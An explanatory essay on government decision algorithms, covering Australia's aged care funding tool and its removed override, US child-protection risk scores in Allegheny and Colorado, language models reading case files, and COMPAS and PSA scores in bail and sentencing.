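The consulting firm Taylor Fry reviewed the data from the 2023 trial. It understood that the department had not yet decided how much authority a person would keep, and wrote in its report, which is among the released papers, that substantial testing would inform that decision. Taylor Fry thought it prudent to run a classification system for a while before letting it determine funding. The firm mainly assessed whether the data were good enough for a system that would work alongside human funding decisions, and explicitly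 left open whether the system would perform well enough to replace human decision-makers.

The government made the decision in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. When senators asked who had made it, Greg Pugh, a more senior official, said only that it was "made by government". Open Forum says the government acted against expert advice. A version of the article on the site QOSHE, *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening* (2026), adds that an expert who helped design the system is unhappy with it.

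The department scheduled its new instructions to assessors for 31 October 2025, the day before they took effect. The override button stayed in the software, but assessors could now use it only to recommend residential care or certain short-term services, such as end-of-life care. They could not use it to move someone from level 3 to level 4. The department would monitor overrides and raise any misuse with the organisations that employ the assessors. It also prepared answers to likely objections. To one that began "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement", it answered that assessors would still use their judgement when completing the questionnaire. To a question about whether assessors could override the result for First Nations people, it answered no, but said assessors should consider using the culturally appropriate tests within the questionnaire.

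The department says it had no choice, because the Rules prescribe the criteria for each level so tightly that a delegate has no authority to approve a different one. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Use of automated decision making by government consultation paper submission* argues that agencies should not automate decisions that require discretion, a position that goes back to advice from the Administrative Review Council in 2004. The new law gets round this principle without quite breaking it, because it removed the discretion before software made the decision. But somebody still has to judge what an unusual client needs, and the people who wrote the Rules and equations did so without meeting that client.

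### The case for a fixed result

The department mainly argues that assessors were inconsistent. Pugh told the Senate committee that under the old system, people with similar needs got very different results depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, about 20–25% of the home care packages assessors approved were at level four, then the highest level, but the share reached 60% in some jurisdictions. Pugh also said some people had been given more than they needed, and cited $4 billion in unspent package funds.

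Differences in need could hardly explain such a large gap between jurisdictions, so the department had a problem to solve. The unspent money is weaker evidence, because people may also leave money unspent when they cannot find a carer or are saving for a crisis. But funding is limited, so when a generous assessor moves one client up a level, less is left for clients with stricter assessors. The Audit Office counted about 113,150 people waiting just for an assessment in October 2025, with an average wait of 53.5 days.

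A fixed formula guarantees the same result for the same answers, but two assessors may record different answers for the same person. Officials said about 24% of assessments took place by telephone, so the assessor could not watch the person move. Pugh acknowledged that the tool is "only as strong as the information entered into it". A consistent algorithm can also give everyone too little. Open Forum warns that the funding the tool allocates may be systematically lower than experts would give, especially for people with cognitive problems, safety risks or complex needs.

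The department could also have made assessors more consistent without removing every override. It could have required written reasons, capped the number of overrides or had a second clinician check them. In the United States, transplant hospitals can ask a board of other doctors to raise a liver patient's score, and the board follows published guidance. The Australian software already asked assessors for a reason whenever they used the override button, and those reasons would have shown the department where assessors thought the algorithm went wrong. At the Senate hearing, officials could not say how many times delegates had challenged a result.

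### How much testing the algorithm had

The department describes its testing as extensive. It says that, in addition to the 2023 trial, more than 200,000 assessments completed in 2024–25 informed changes to the algorithm. But Aged Care Guide, a website for people seeking care, reports that the algorithm "was never trialled before rollout". The two accounts seem to be about different things. The department used a great deal of data from the questionnaire to adjust the algorithm, but this did not test whether the final version gave people the right level of support.

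Rintoul reports in *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies* that officials told a later hearing they had not consulted anyone on the final algorithm. An outside organisation had examined the data behind it, but no provider, advocacy group or independent expert had audited its results. Blair Comley, the department's secretary, said that the department had its own clinicians and that people exaggerated the difference between the final algorithm and the versions the department had validated. He found it difficult to say whether the final version was, for example, "97 per cent the same". He thought public policy was moving from evaluating only the finished product to checking each step along the way.

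Checking each step is sensible, but a check at the end is still needed. The American lung score went through years of consultation and simulation, yet officials found the mistake in its blood-type points only when they looked at who was getting transplants. A late change to a few weights can also move many people between funding levels, even if the algorithm remains 97% the same.

The trial data had gaps as well. Each of the scales for urinary incontinence, faecal incontinence and depression was used in fewer than 3% of the 22,002 assessments, or about 660 at most. Taylor Fry thought this was probably because few participants met the criteria for those scales. Assessors also seldom used the tests of memory and thinking during the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them to.

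Open Forum makes the more general criticism that errors compound when the algorithm combines the results of the questionnaire's 11 validated tests, each of which has its own error rate. If each test were right 95% of the time and the errors were independent, all 11 would be right for only 57% of people (0.95¹¹). This calculation overstates the problem, because assessors use only the tests each case needs, and a small error often leaves the funding level unchanged. But it shows that validating each test separately does not validate the funding level the algorithm produces.

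Pocock suggested testing the algorithm more directly by having clinicians independently assess a set of older people and comparing their conclusions with the algorithm's. Clinicians would sometimes disagree with each other, so the comparison should measure that too. If the algorithm differed from the average clinician no more than clinicians differed among themselves, the department's case would be much stronger.

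### Complaints and reviews

Pocock told the estimates hearing about a man with badly impaired sight who knew his house well enough to reach the toilet. The algorithm classed him as mobile and continent and gave him level 2. He could not see whether things were dirty or which medicines he was taking, and Pocock said any experienced clinician would have put him at level 4, which at launch provided $13,662 a year more. His daughter moved in and used up her long-service leave while he waited for a new assessment. This is one side's account of a single case, but it shows how every answer on a form can be accurate and still lead to the wrong amount of care, and a delegate who checked only for accuracy would have approved the result.

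The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) also mentions flaws in the tool, alongside long waits, higher prices and the contributions people pay towards their care. It concludes that the programme's settings are too often speeding up older people's decline. With so many changes at once, it is hard to tell how much of the harm comes from the algorithm.

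People who disagree with their funding level have 28 days to ask the department to review it. By the April hearing, the department had registered around 800 requests for review of assessment decisions under the new Act. It had finished 181, and 24 of them, or 13%, had produced a different decision. Aged Care Guide later gave a fuller breakdown:

| Outcome of review | Number |
|---|---|
| Decision affirmed | 92 |
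| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| Request had no legal standing | 102 |

Reviewers thus changed 59% of the decisions they affirmed or altered, but only 24% of all 541. Neither figure measures the algorithm's error rate, because people who ask for a review are more likely than others to have a bad result, and some people with bad results never ask. Some of the changes may also have corrected wrong answers on the form. The high number of withdrawals is difficult to interpret without knowing why people withdrew.

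In August 2026 the ABC television programme Four Corners investigated the tool. The Australian Greens' *Greens Call on Labor to scrap broken aged care assessment tool* (2026) says the investigation revealed that the government had designed the tool to under-assess people's needs and priority. The Greens were campaigning for an override at the time, so their summary is not neutral. The claim is much more serious than a complaint about untested software, because it would mean that the government intended the low results.

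### Robodebt and the Ombudsman's findings

Many critics compare the tool to Robodebt, an automated scheme from the late 2010s that pursued welfare recipients for debts many of them did not owe. The scheme needed only simple arithmetic, not machine learning. It often divided a person's yearly income from tax records evenly across the year's 26 fortnights. Someone who earned $13,000 in the first half of a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits, would appear to have earned $500 in every fortnight, including those on benefits. The scheme treated the apparent overpayment as a debt unless the person could show otherwise.

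A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on Robodebt in 2023. It made 57 recommendations, including a body to monitor automated decisions across government, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's aged care advisory panel, has compared the aged care system with Robodebt because assessors cannot depart from the algorithm even when they disagree with it. The two differ legally, because Robodebt's income averaging was unlawful, while the aged care rules require the delegate to accept the algorithm's result. But both leave the affected person to find the mistake and pursue it.

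The Ombudsman began investigating complaints about the tool in April 2026. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) reported that the inquiry would not examine the algorithm itself. MND Australia, a charity for people with motor neurone disease, objected in *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) that the inquiry could therefore miss the central issue.

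The Ombudsman's report came out on 26 October. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman found the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably, and that public information did not adequately explain how answers led to results. The Ombudsman also found that the department had failed to comply with two of the Royal Commission's recommendations. One called for a way to seek review, a plain-language explanation of automated decisions and public access to the rules and algorithms behind them. The other called for the monitoring body.

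The department cited its trials, but the Ombudsman replied that both the tool and the law had changed since then. The Ombudsman did not check the clinical accuracy of the results or measure how often they were wrong. The criticism is therefore about how the department ran and explained the system, and it could apply even if the algorithm were accurate.

On 6 October, shortly before the report appeared, the department published information about the algorithm that sets funding levels. The Ombudsman welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use the information to reproduce assessment results. Reproducibility is a good standard for a system-level explanation because it is easy to check. A statistician who enters a client's answers should get the same funding level as the department. If she does, she can change one answer at a time and tell the client which answers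 affected the result, which is the decision-level explanation that assessors have been unable to give.

### Proposals to restore human judgement

The opposition senator Anne Ruston introduced a bill to restore the override, the Aged Care Amendment (Restoring Human Override for Aged Care Needs Assessments) Bill 2026. According to HelloCare (2026), the bill would let assessors change a result if, in their clinical judgement, it was inaccurate. Notices to older people would have to explain how the tool had been used, and anyone assessed since November 2025 could seek a new assessment. The Greens co-sponsored the bill, and the Senate passed it in July against the government's wishes. It still had to pass the House of Representatives, where the government has a majority. It had evidently not become law by late October, when the Ombudsman found that assessors still had no authority to replace a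 result.

The Ombudsman recommended giving assessment delegates a similar power to substitute their own decision when the algorithm's result was clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department "noted" this recommendation without accepting it and pointed to a narrower process for escalating complex cases.

The government has proposed a more limited change of its own. Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, welcomed an announcement that new legislation would let a person intervene when a funding level or priority was "clearly incorrect". The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027.

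These wordings could lead to different results for the man with impaired sight. Under Ruston's bill, an assessor who thought level 2 was too low could raise it. The Ombudsman's version would probably help him too, since leaving him unable to identify his medicines is hard to call clinically appropriate. Under the government's version, he has a strong case if "incorrect" means that the level does not meet his needs, but none if it means that someone entered a wrong answer or the software miscalculated, because the form described him accurately. His circumstances may not count as exceptional either, as many older people have poor sight.

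In an interim report in November 2026, a Senate committee recommended letting clinicians override the algorithms and reviewing how much older people pay towards their care, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026). Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026) reports that the committee wanted the law changed immediately and blamed flawed scoring for severe delays in care.

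The department's original worry would return if assessors in one state used a broad override far more often than those in another. The department could watch for this by publishing how often each assessment organisation changed a result, in which direction and why. An override helps only people whose assessors notice a problem. If the equations undervalue dementia, for example, correcting the weights would help everyone with dementia, including those whose assessors trust the software.

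The government has announced an independent review of how the tool sets funding levels and priority. The review is due to report in the first half of 2027, when the algorithm will have been setting funding levels for at least fourteen months.

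## Child protection in the United States: a risk score shown to caseworkers

Staff at the child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, can usually change the result their software produces, unlike Australia's aged care assessors. When someone reports that a child may be at risk, a model trained on county records gives the family a score from 1 to 20. The staff then decide whether to send an investigator.

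If a child protection agency misses a case of abuse, the abuse may continue, and some children die, as *Kentucky kids died even after state learned of abuse* (News From The States, 2026) reports. But an investigation can be intrusive and traumatic for a family that has done nothing wrong. Agencies also cannot visit everyone, so visiting one family may mean not visiting another. Grimon and Mills report in *Better Together?* (2026) that American agencies investigate about 37% of children at some point before adulthood. Yet in California, most children whom investigators first confirmed as victims between 2014 and 2019 had been the subject of an earlier report that nobody investigated.

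Many reports do not allege violence. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017) listed poor supervision, unsafe or dirty homes, truancy and parents' drug use among the concerns behind more than 10,000 calls in 2016, and noted that some of these problems come from poverty. The score is for calls like these. Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate allegations of physical or sexual abuse regardless of the score.

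### How the Allegheny score works

Allegheny County introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016 because staff could look up hundreds of facts about a family but struggled to use them systematically. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports that the tool's developers trained it on the county's referrals from April 2010 to July 2014. The records included information about everyone connected with a report, such as their welfare benefits, criminal justice history, use of public mental health services and earlier contact with child protection.

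The first version, used until November 2018, had two models (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*). One predicted whether somebody would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate. The other predicted whether the county would place the child in foster care within two years if it did investigate.

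The models predict repeat reports and foster placement, not abuse itself. Feuding parents may report each other repeatedly, and the county itself decides on foster placements, so a model trained on placements can reproduce any bias in those decisions. On its web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, current in October 2026, Allegheny County describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. The county previously described it as predicting future involvement in child welfare, which is closer to what the models were built to do.

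Each step on the scale covers a twentieth of the predictions, so a 20 from either model puts a child in the riskiest 5%. Staff see only the highest score that either model gives to any child in the report. Suppose one child scores 1 for the risk of a new report and 15 for the risk of foster care, and a sibling scores 10 and 3. The screen shows 15, which counts as high risk. Larger families therefore have more chances of a high score.

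Staff could disregard most scores. But if a child's foster care score was 18 or more, the screen showed a "mandatory" label, and only a supervisor, who had to document the reasons, could decide against investigating. The label made investigation the default, though between a fifth and a third of labelled cases were not investigated, depending on which dataset researchers used.

### How staff responded to wrong scores

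For more than a year after the launch, a software fault gave the models some wrong inputs. Database queries wrongly returned zeros, so a parent's criminal record, for example, could be left out of the calculation. Most of the resulting errors were small. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared the corrected ones with those staff had seen. Their data covered 11,802 referrals from before and after the launch in which staff were free to decide.

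Staff paid some attention to the tool. They still investigated about 45% of cases overall, but among cases that deserved the mandatory label, the share rose from 58% to 71%. But they did not follow the tool blindly. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, but only 15% of the others.

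Staff were less successful when a score was too high. They investigated 57% of the cases that were labelled mandatory by mistake, compared with 66% of all cases with that label. Needing the supervisor's approval may have been one obstacle. Staff who fear missing an abused child also have a reason to go along with a high score.

These results show that staff used information besides the score, but not that they knew when the score was wrong. They could hear the caller and open the original records, where the missing facts still appeared. The corrected score is also only a prediction, so agreeing with it does not prove that a decision was right. De-Arteaga and colleagues suspect that experience from before the tool's launch helped, and wonder whether newer staff would do as well. They also think that displaying the facts behind each score might have helped staff spot the zeros, or might have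 led them to trust the summary and stop checking the records.

### Racial disparities with and without staff discretion

Cheng and colleagues compared what county staff did between August 2016 and May 2018 with a hypothetical policy based on the score alone, which would have investigated every child whose family scored 15 or more. They found that the policy would have produced a 20-percentage-point gap between Black and white children in the share investigated, while the actual gap was 9 points.

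The county then told them that their dataset contained errors. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, repeated the work with corrected data:

| Who decided | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
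| Staff with the score | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Score alone, at 15 or above | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

Staff prevented most of the gap that the score alone would have created. But the remaining gap was almost as large as the one before the county had a tool, so this is not evidence that introducing the score made decisions much more equal. The comparison also somewhat exaggerates how much staff reduced the gap. On these figures, the score-only policy would have investigated about 59% of Black and white children combined, while staff investigated about 47%. In the original data, the score-only gap was larger at a threshold of 15 than at almost any other threshold from 10 to 20, though the staff gap was smaller than the score-only gap at all of them.

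A difference in investigation rates can be fair, since children in one group may face more danger or need more help. Deciding whether it is requires knowing which investigations were warranted, and the county's records cannot fully show that.

### What staff knew about the score

In July 2021 some of the same researchers watched and interviewed nine hotline workers and four supervisors. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) found that most of these staff knew very little about how the score worked or what data it used, even after years of using it. One worker asked the interviewer which facts went into the score.

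The county publishes detailed documents about the model but told its staff little about it, because the designers worried that workers would adjust the inputs to get the score they wanted. An outsider who read the documents could therefore know more about the model than the person deciding whether to send an investigator. In Australia, by contrast, the government withheld part of the aged care formula from everyone.

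The staff tried to work out how the tool scored families. They read a family's history, guessed the score and compared their guess with the actual score. Some recalculated a score without one relative to see what difference that person made, which is an informal version of the test that researchers recommend for opaque models. The guesses were often good, but some scores still baffled experienced workers.

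Staff used what they knew about a family to decide when to disregard its score. In one case, the score seemed high because the records included a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, the score was low, but the caller described worrying behaviour by a visiting relative whom the model did not include. They also recognised "retaliation reports" by separated parents, which could raise a family's score without showing any danger to the child.

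Workers can also count a fact twice, as the employment caseworker might with the client who cannot drive. In 2018 the developers added broad categories of allegation, such as drug use by a carer, to the model's inputs. The score may therefore already reflect a caller's mention of drugs when a worker adjusts for it again. The county reasonably feared manipulation, but withholding the list of inputs made this mistake harder to avoid. Four of the nine hotline workers had never done the job without the tool, so they lacked the earlier experience that De-Arteaga and colleagues thought important.

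### The outcomes nobody observes

Suppose a child scores 19 and the staff decide not to investigate. If the child is still at home two years later, the score looks too high, but an investigator might have found grounds for foster care. If the staff do investigate and the family gets help, the child may also stay safely at home. The score again looks too high, even though the investigation may have kept the child safe.

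Each child has two possible outcomes, and the agency observes only one of them. Let H₀ be the chance of serious harm without an investigation and H₁ the chance with one. What a visit achieves is

benefit = H₀ − H₁.

Suppose Mia's chance of harm is 40% without a visit and 35% with one, while Leo's is 20% without and 5% with. Mia is at greater risk, so a model that predicted H₀ perfectly would rank her first. But a visit would reduce Leo's risk by 15 percentage points, three times the reduction for Mia.

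This problem undermines attempts to tell whether the staff or the score was more accurate. Cheng and colleagues counted an investigation as correct if the child went into foster care within two years or somebody reported the child again within two months. They counted a decision not to investigate as correct if neither happened. As they acknowledge, the decision itself affects both outcomes. Correcting the data also reversed their result. In the original data, the score was right for 51.0% of children and the staff for 46.5%. In the corrected data, the score was right for 48.4% and the staff for 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that these analyses could not establish which was more accurate.

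### A randomised trial in Colorado

A randomised trial can show whether children do better on average when staff see a score, although it cannot reveal both outcomes for any one child. Grimon and Mills ran such a trial in a large, mostly white county in Colorado from November 2020 to March 2022. It covered 4,681 children, and they randomised by household so that a family reported again stayed in the same group.

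The Colorado model was a logistic regression trained on about 500,000 records of reported children. It predicted whether the agency would remove a child from home within two years, mostly from the household's past contact with child protection. Given one child whom the agency later removed and one whom it did not, the model scored the removed child higher about 76% of the time. The designers left out race, ethnicity and disability. The model did not use the new allegation either.

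Each weekday morning, teams of about five workers discussed the latest reports. They read the allegation aloud, and then one of them, usually the supervisor, looked up the score. For families in the treatment group, the screen showed a score from 1 to 20 for each child, with the highest displayed most prominently. It also showed how often children with each score were removed from home, from under 0.5% at a score of 1 to 48% at 20, but gave no reasons for the score. The screen showed no score for families in the control group. Workers did not have to look at the score, but they recorded it in their notes in 73% of the cases where one was available. The team then had to agree unanimously on what to do, and even the highest score did not require an investigation.

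The researchers measured harm using statewide hospital records, which neither the agency nor the model's developers controlled. They combined six kinds of visit associated with abuse or neglect into an index, counting visits starting 30 days after the family entered the trial. Each p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the score had no effect.

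| Outcome | Without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm index, in standard deviations | 0 | −0.05 | 0.046 |
| Injury visits per child | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Urgent visits per child | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Visits with confirmed maltreatment per child | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |
| Children in the worst 1% of the index | 1.5% | −60% | 0.004 |

Children who went into foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the index than other children, a difference about nine times the average effect. The fall in the worst 1% amounts to roughly 20 children.

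This evidence is promising but not overwhelming. All six kinds of visit became less common, but none of these changes was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers had specified the six measures in advance, but not the index that combines them or the analysis of the worst 1%. A simpler count of relevant visits fell by 13%, with a p-value of 0.10. In some treatment cases the tool was temporarily unavailable, and those children did no better than the control group, which supports the result.

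The teams did not investigate more families overall, or more of those with high scores, so the improvement seems to have come from choosing different families to investigate. Among children whom the agency did not visit at first, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower when staff had seen the score. Randomisation had made the two groups alike at the start, so staff with the score were apparently better at recognising which children they could safely leave alone. Investigators also found injuries more often when staff had the score, in about 11% of the children they visited compared with 6% without it.

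### Effects on different groups of children

In the control group, girls and Black, Hispanic and low-income children suffered more harm than other children. The score appeared to reduce these differences by 50–80%, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out no change. An earlier version of the study had reported a highly significant overall result, but that result depended on a software error.

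When staff did not see the score, they were about 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child with a below-average score than another child with a similar score. This difference largely disappeared when they saw the score. The result is uncertain because the whole trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the subgroups in this comparison had as few as 23. The researchers detected no increase in harm among the low-scoring Black children whom staff no longer investigated, but with so few children they could easily have missed one.

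### Why a score might help people who do not follow it

The risk score improved decisions even though it did not make staff investigate more high-scoring families. Grimon and Mills suggest that it saved the teams from piecing together a family's history and let them concentrate on what had changed. A high score might also reflect a history that the agency had already dealt with. The agency had investigated 30% of the children with the highest score within the previous year, and another visit to them might have achieved little. The teams may have been looking for children like Leo, whom a visit would help most, while the model ranked children like Mia first.

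The notes from the meetings offer some support. With the score, teams were 4.3 percentage points more likely to use words about timing, such as "new" or "prior", and 4.1 points more likely to mention siblings or custody. Almost all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. But the researchers chose the word lists themselves, and the changes were small. It is also possible that seeing any number at all simply reminded staff to consider the family's past.

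*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) uses word-for-word transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. Workers disregarded mid-range scores and noticed very high or low ones, but rarely changed a decision to match. When they disagreed with a score, they said that the model put too much weight on history and lacked context. Their explanations could reflect good judgement or be a convenient way to dismiss unwelcome advice, and the transcripts alone cannot show which. The Colorado results suggest that a score can still be useful to people who talk about it in this way.

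The Colorado staff received no explanation of individual scores, but they had been taught what the model predicted and knew that it summarised the past and left out the new allegation. They could therefore combine the score with the caller's account without counting the same facts twice. For someone who makes the final decision, a clear statement of what a model leaves out may be more useful than a list of reasons for each score.

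### Whether the score would have done better alone

The score alone did not decide cases for any group in the trial, because state law would not allow it. An agency must investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family has no history, and cannot investigate merely because a score is high. Grimon and Mills instead estimated how well the score alone could have done. They imagined investigating the 30% of children in the control group with the highest scores, which matched the actual rate of investigation.

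- Where the staff and the score agreed, they used the child's actual outcome.
- Where the staff had investigated but the score would not have, they assumed the child would have been no worse off without the visit. This favours the score.
- Where only the score would have sent an investigator, they reduced the child's actual harm y by an assumed benefit R, but never below the lowest possible level L. The estimate is max(y − R, L).

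They then tried different values of R. Staff who saw the score did slightly better than this generous version of the score alone, unless a visit reduced harm by more than one standard deviation, which is implausibly large. The difference was not statistically significant, so the data fit the claim that people and the score work better together but do not establish it. Relying on the score alone would also have meant investigating more Hispanic and low-income children than staff did without any score, and the researchers found no sign that this would have made those children safer.

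They also considered a mandatory threshold like Allegheny's, under which staff would have had to investigate every child who scored 20. In the control group, children with that score who received no visit went on to suffer harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. Among those left unvisited when staff could see the score, the figure was only 0.1. With the score visible, the threshold would have added visits for little gain, though this estimate rests on few children.

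The trial's results may not hold elsewhere. Colorado's teams had several people who could challenge a hasty reading of the score, whereas in Allegheny one worker makes a recommendation and a supervisor decides. Hospital records leave out abuse that never leads to treatment, and families who entered the trial late were followed only briefly. The study is also part of a research programme led by two of the Allegheny tool's developers, although its outcomes were evaluated with separate hospital data.

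### Objections from families and civil-rights groups

Many critics object to the data. Families who use public services leave more records than families who pay privately, so asking for help can make a parent look riskier. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, a 2023 study of how these tools work in practice, discusses research arguing that such families already face excessive surveillance, which then becomes part of the model. The second version of the Allegheny tool stopped using welfare benefits as an input but added birth records. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) has also criticized the tool. *Allegheny County DHS Decisions & Policies Regarding Rights, Services and Protections*, a local website, lists the ACLU's article alongside Associated Press reports about Justice Department scrutiny and the possible flagging of parents with disabilities.

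Cheng and colleagues report that the National Coalition for Child Protection Reform, a campaign group, and the political scientist Virginia Eubanks fear that a future government might automate the decisions to save money. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies, including documents about the Allegheny tool, in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022). He concluded that people generally cannot oversee algorithms as these policies expect, and that the promise of oversight makes flawed tools seem acceptable. Studies of judges give some support to this pessimism.

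The county replies that the tool supports professional judgement and does not replace it. Officials point to years of consultation, independent evaluations and an ethical review that approved the tool particularly because it was more accurate than earlier methods. Accuracy is a weak basis for that approval. According to Cheng and colleagues, the county's own impact evaluation found better accuracy among children whom staff investigated but possibly slightly worse accuracy among those they did not. It also found a smaller racial gap in investigations, but possibly a larger one in accuracy. In the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Using a Machine Learning Tool to Support High-Stakes Decisions in Child Protection*, the tool's developers defend it as an example of user-centred design. But workers interviewed in 2021 did not know what the score contained.

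Agencies also argue that ignoring useful records would endanger children. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) cites research in which families and workers saw considerable benefit in some proposed uses of such tools. The Colorado trial is the kind of evidence that Green wants agencies to produce before they rely on human oversight. But it doesn't address the objection of parents who think the state investigates too many families, because the trial kept the number of investigations about the same and tested only which families were investigated.

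An American Civil Liberties Union survey, cited in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, found that 26 states had considered predictive tools for child welfare by 2021. Los Angeles County and Illinois had already abandoned commercial systems after short trials because of high error rates and opacity. Los Angeles County later worked on a new system with the developers of Allegheny County's tool. In October 2026, Allegheny County still described its tool as in use and was advising other places on similar models.

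### Language models in case files

Newer projects use language models to read and organise case files instead of scoring families. Schwartz's *Using AI to Improve Child Welfare* describes American states adopting AI to reduce paperwork and help workers find policies and case information. These uses seem more modest than predicting harm, but they carry the same risk of omissions as the summaries of British asylum interviews.

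In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) tested language models with a large Canadian child welfare agency that was worried about keeping families under supervision for too long. Each family has a service plan with goals, such as a father learning to control his anger. The researchers used Llama 3.1 to find case notes relevant to these goals and compared its answers with their own labels. They could run this model locally to protect confidential files. A separate program grouped the notes by theme.

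The tools could help workers notice progress or gaps, such as a goal that nobody had followed up. They missed changes in a case that took social work judgement to recognise, which is where workers most wanted help. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and the best models of 2026 are much more capable, so they may avoid some of these failures. A better model would still depend on what caseworkers had written down. If they have recorded that the father shouts less, but not that his children are still afraid of him, a summary may show only that he is making progress.

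## Bail and sentencing in the United States: what judges do with a risk score

American judges see risk scores mainly when deciding whether an arrested person can await trial at home and when sentencing someone who has been convicted. In either decision, a judge can err by jailing people who would have caused no trouble or by leaving others exposed to crime. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) cites a 2020 survey that found algorithms somewhere in every state's criminal justice system.

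The company Equivant keeps the formula of COMPAS, the tool in the Loomis case, secret, so outsiders disagree about what kind of model it is. Albright calls it a black-box machine-learning model with hundreds of inputs. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in courts, cites attempts to reconstruct the formula which suggest that COMPAS works much like an ordinary regression. If so, COMPAS is opaque largely because its formula is secret, and Equivant could make it much less opaque by publishing the weights.

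The philanthropic organisation Arnold Ventures funded the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), whose weights are published. The PSA uses nine facts about a defendant's age and criminal history, and leaves out race and gender. Its developers fitted a regression to about 750,000 past cases and rounded the weights to whole numbers, so a clerk can work out the result by hand. A defendant gets one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for violent crime.

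A second step turns these scores into advice, such as whether to require cash bail. According to *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), local officials, prosecutors and public defenders choose what to recommend for each combination of scores. Two counties can therefore give the same person identical scores but opposite recommendations. Each recommendation depends on both the scores' predictions and how bad the county thinks each kind of mistake is.

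Neither tool is very accurate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools, including both. The tools ranked a person who went on to miss court or reoffend as riskier than a person who did not between 64% and 73% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

### Loomis's objection and the court's answer

Loomis's lawyer, Rosenberg (2016), argued that the COMPAS scores had violated his client's right to due process because they took gender into account, their secrecy prevented Loomis from challenging their scientific validity, and relying on them denied him an individualised sentence. The Wisconsin Supreme Court considered all three arguments in *State v. Loomis* (2016).

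The court defended the use of gender on the grounds that men and women reoffend at different rates, so including it made the scores more accurate. It answered the objection about secrecy by saying that Loomis could check his questionnaire answers and criminal record for mistakes. That would let a defendant correct a wrong date but not object that the tool gave too much weight to, say, his age at first arrest, whereas a defendant with a PSA score can do both.

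The court also required written warnings in any report that gives a sentencing judge COMPAS scores. The warnings cover the secrecy of the method, the fact that the scores describe groups rather than individuals, studies suggesting that the tool rates too many minority defendants as high-risk, and the lack of any test on Wisconsin's population. Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* reports that the court drew its concern about race partly from an analysis by the news organisation ProPublica. These warnings are hard to act on, because a judge who reads that a score may be too high for a Black defendant is not told how much to lower it and cannot work that out while the formula is secret.

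The court relied on the judge's discretion to keep sentences individual and to deal with the remaining problems. Judges could consider scores but not let them determine a sentence, and Loomis's sentence stood because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without them. Green thinks this reasoning is self-defeating, because a score that never changes a sentence is useless and one that improves sentencing has to change some of them. The criticism applies better to the court's treatment of Loomis than to its general rule, since evidence can tip a close case without being decisive in most, as a character reference sometimes does. But the rule assumes that judges can tell how much a score has influenced them, and Green cites experiments in which people changed their decisions in response to a score without noticing.

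### A randomised trial in Dane County

Dane County, Wisconsin, tested what happens when judges see the PSA. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, clerks calculated scores for everyone due at a first hearing, but gave the judge the printout only if the case number was even. The judge also had a police officer's account of the arrest and sometimes heard about the person's job and family. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) analysed 1,891 cases from the first year. The percentages below come from its published counts. A signature bond is a written promise to return to court, with no money to pay.

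| | Judge without the PSA (943 cases) | Judge with the PSA (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Missed a court date | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| New crime | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| New violent crime | 5.2% | 6.3% |

The PSA made little overall difference to the judge's decisions. It may have made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter with high-risk men, but there was no sign that it changed racial differences in those decisions.

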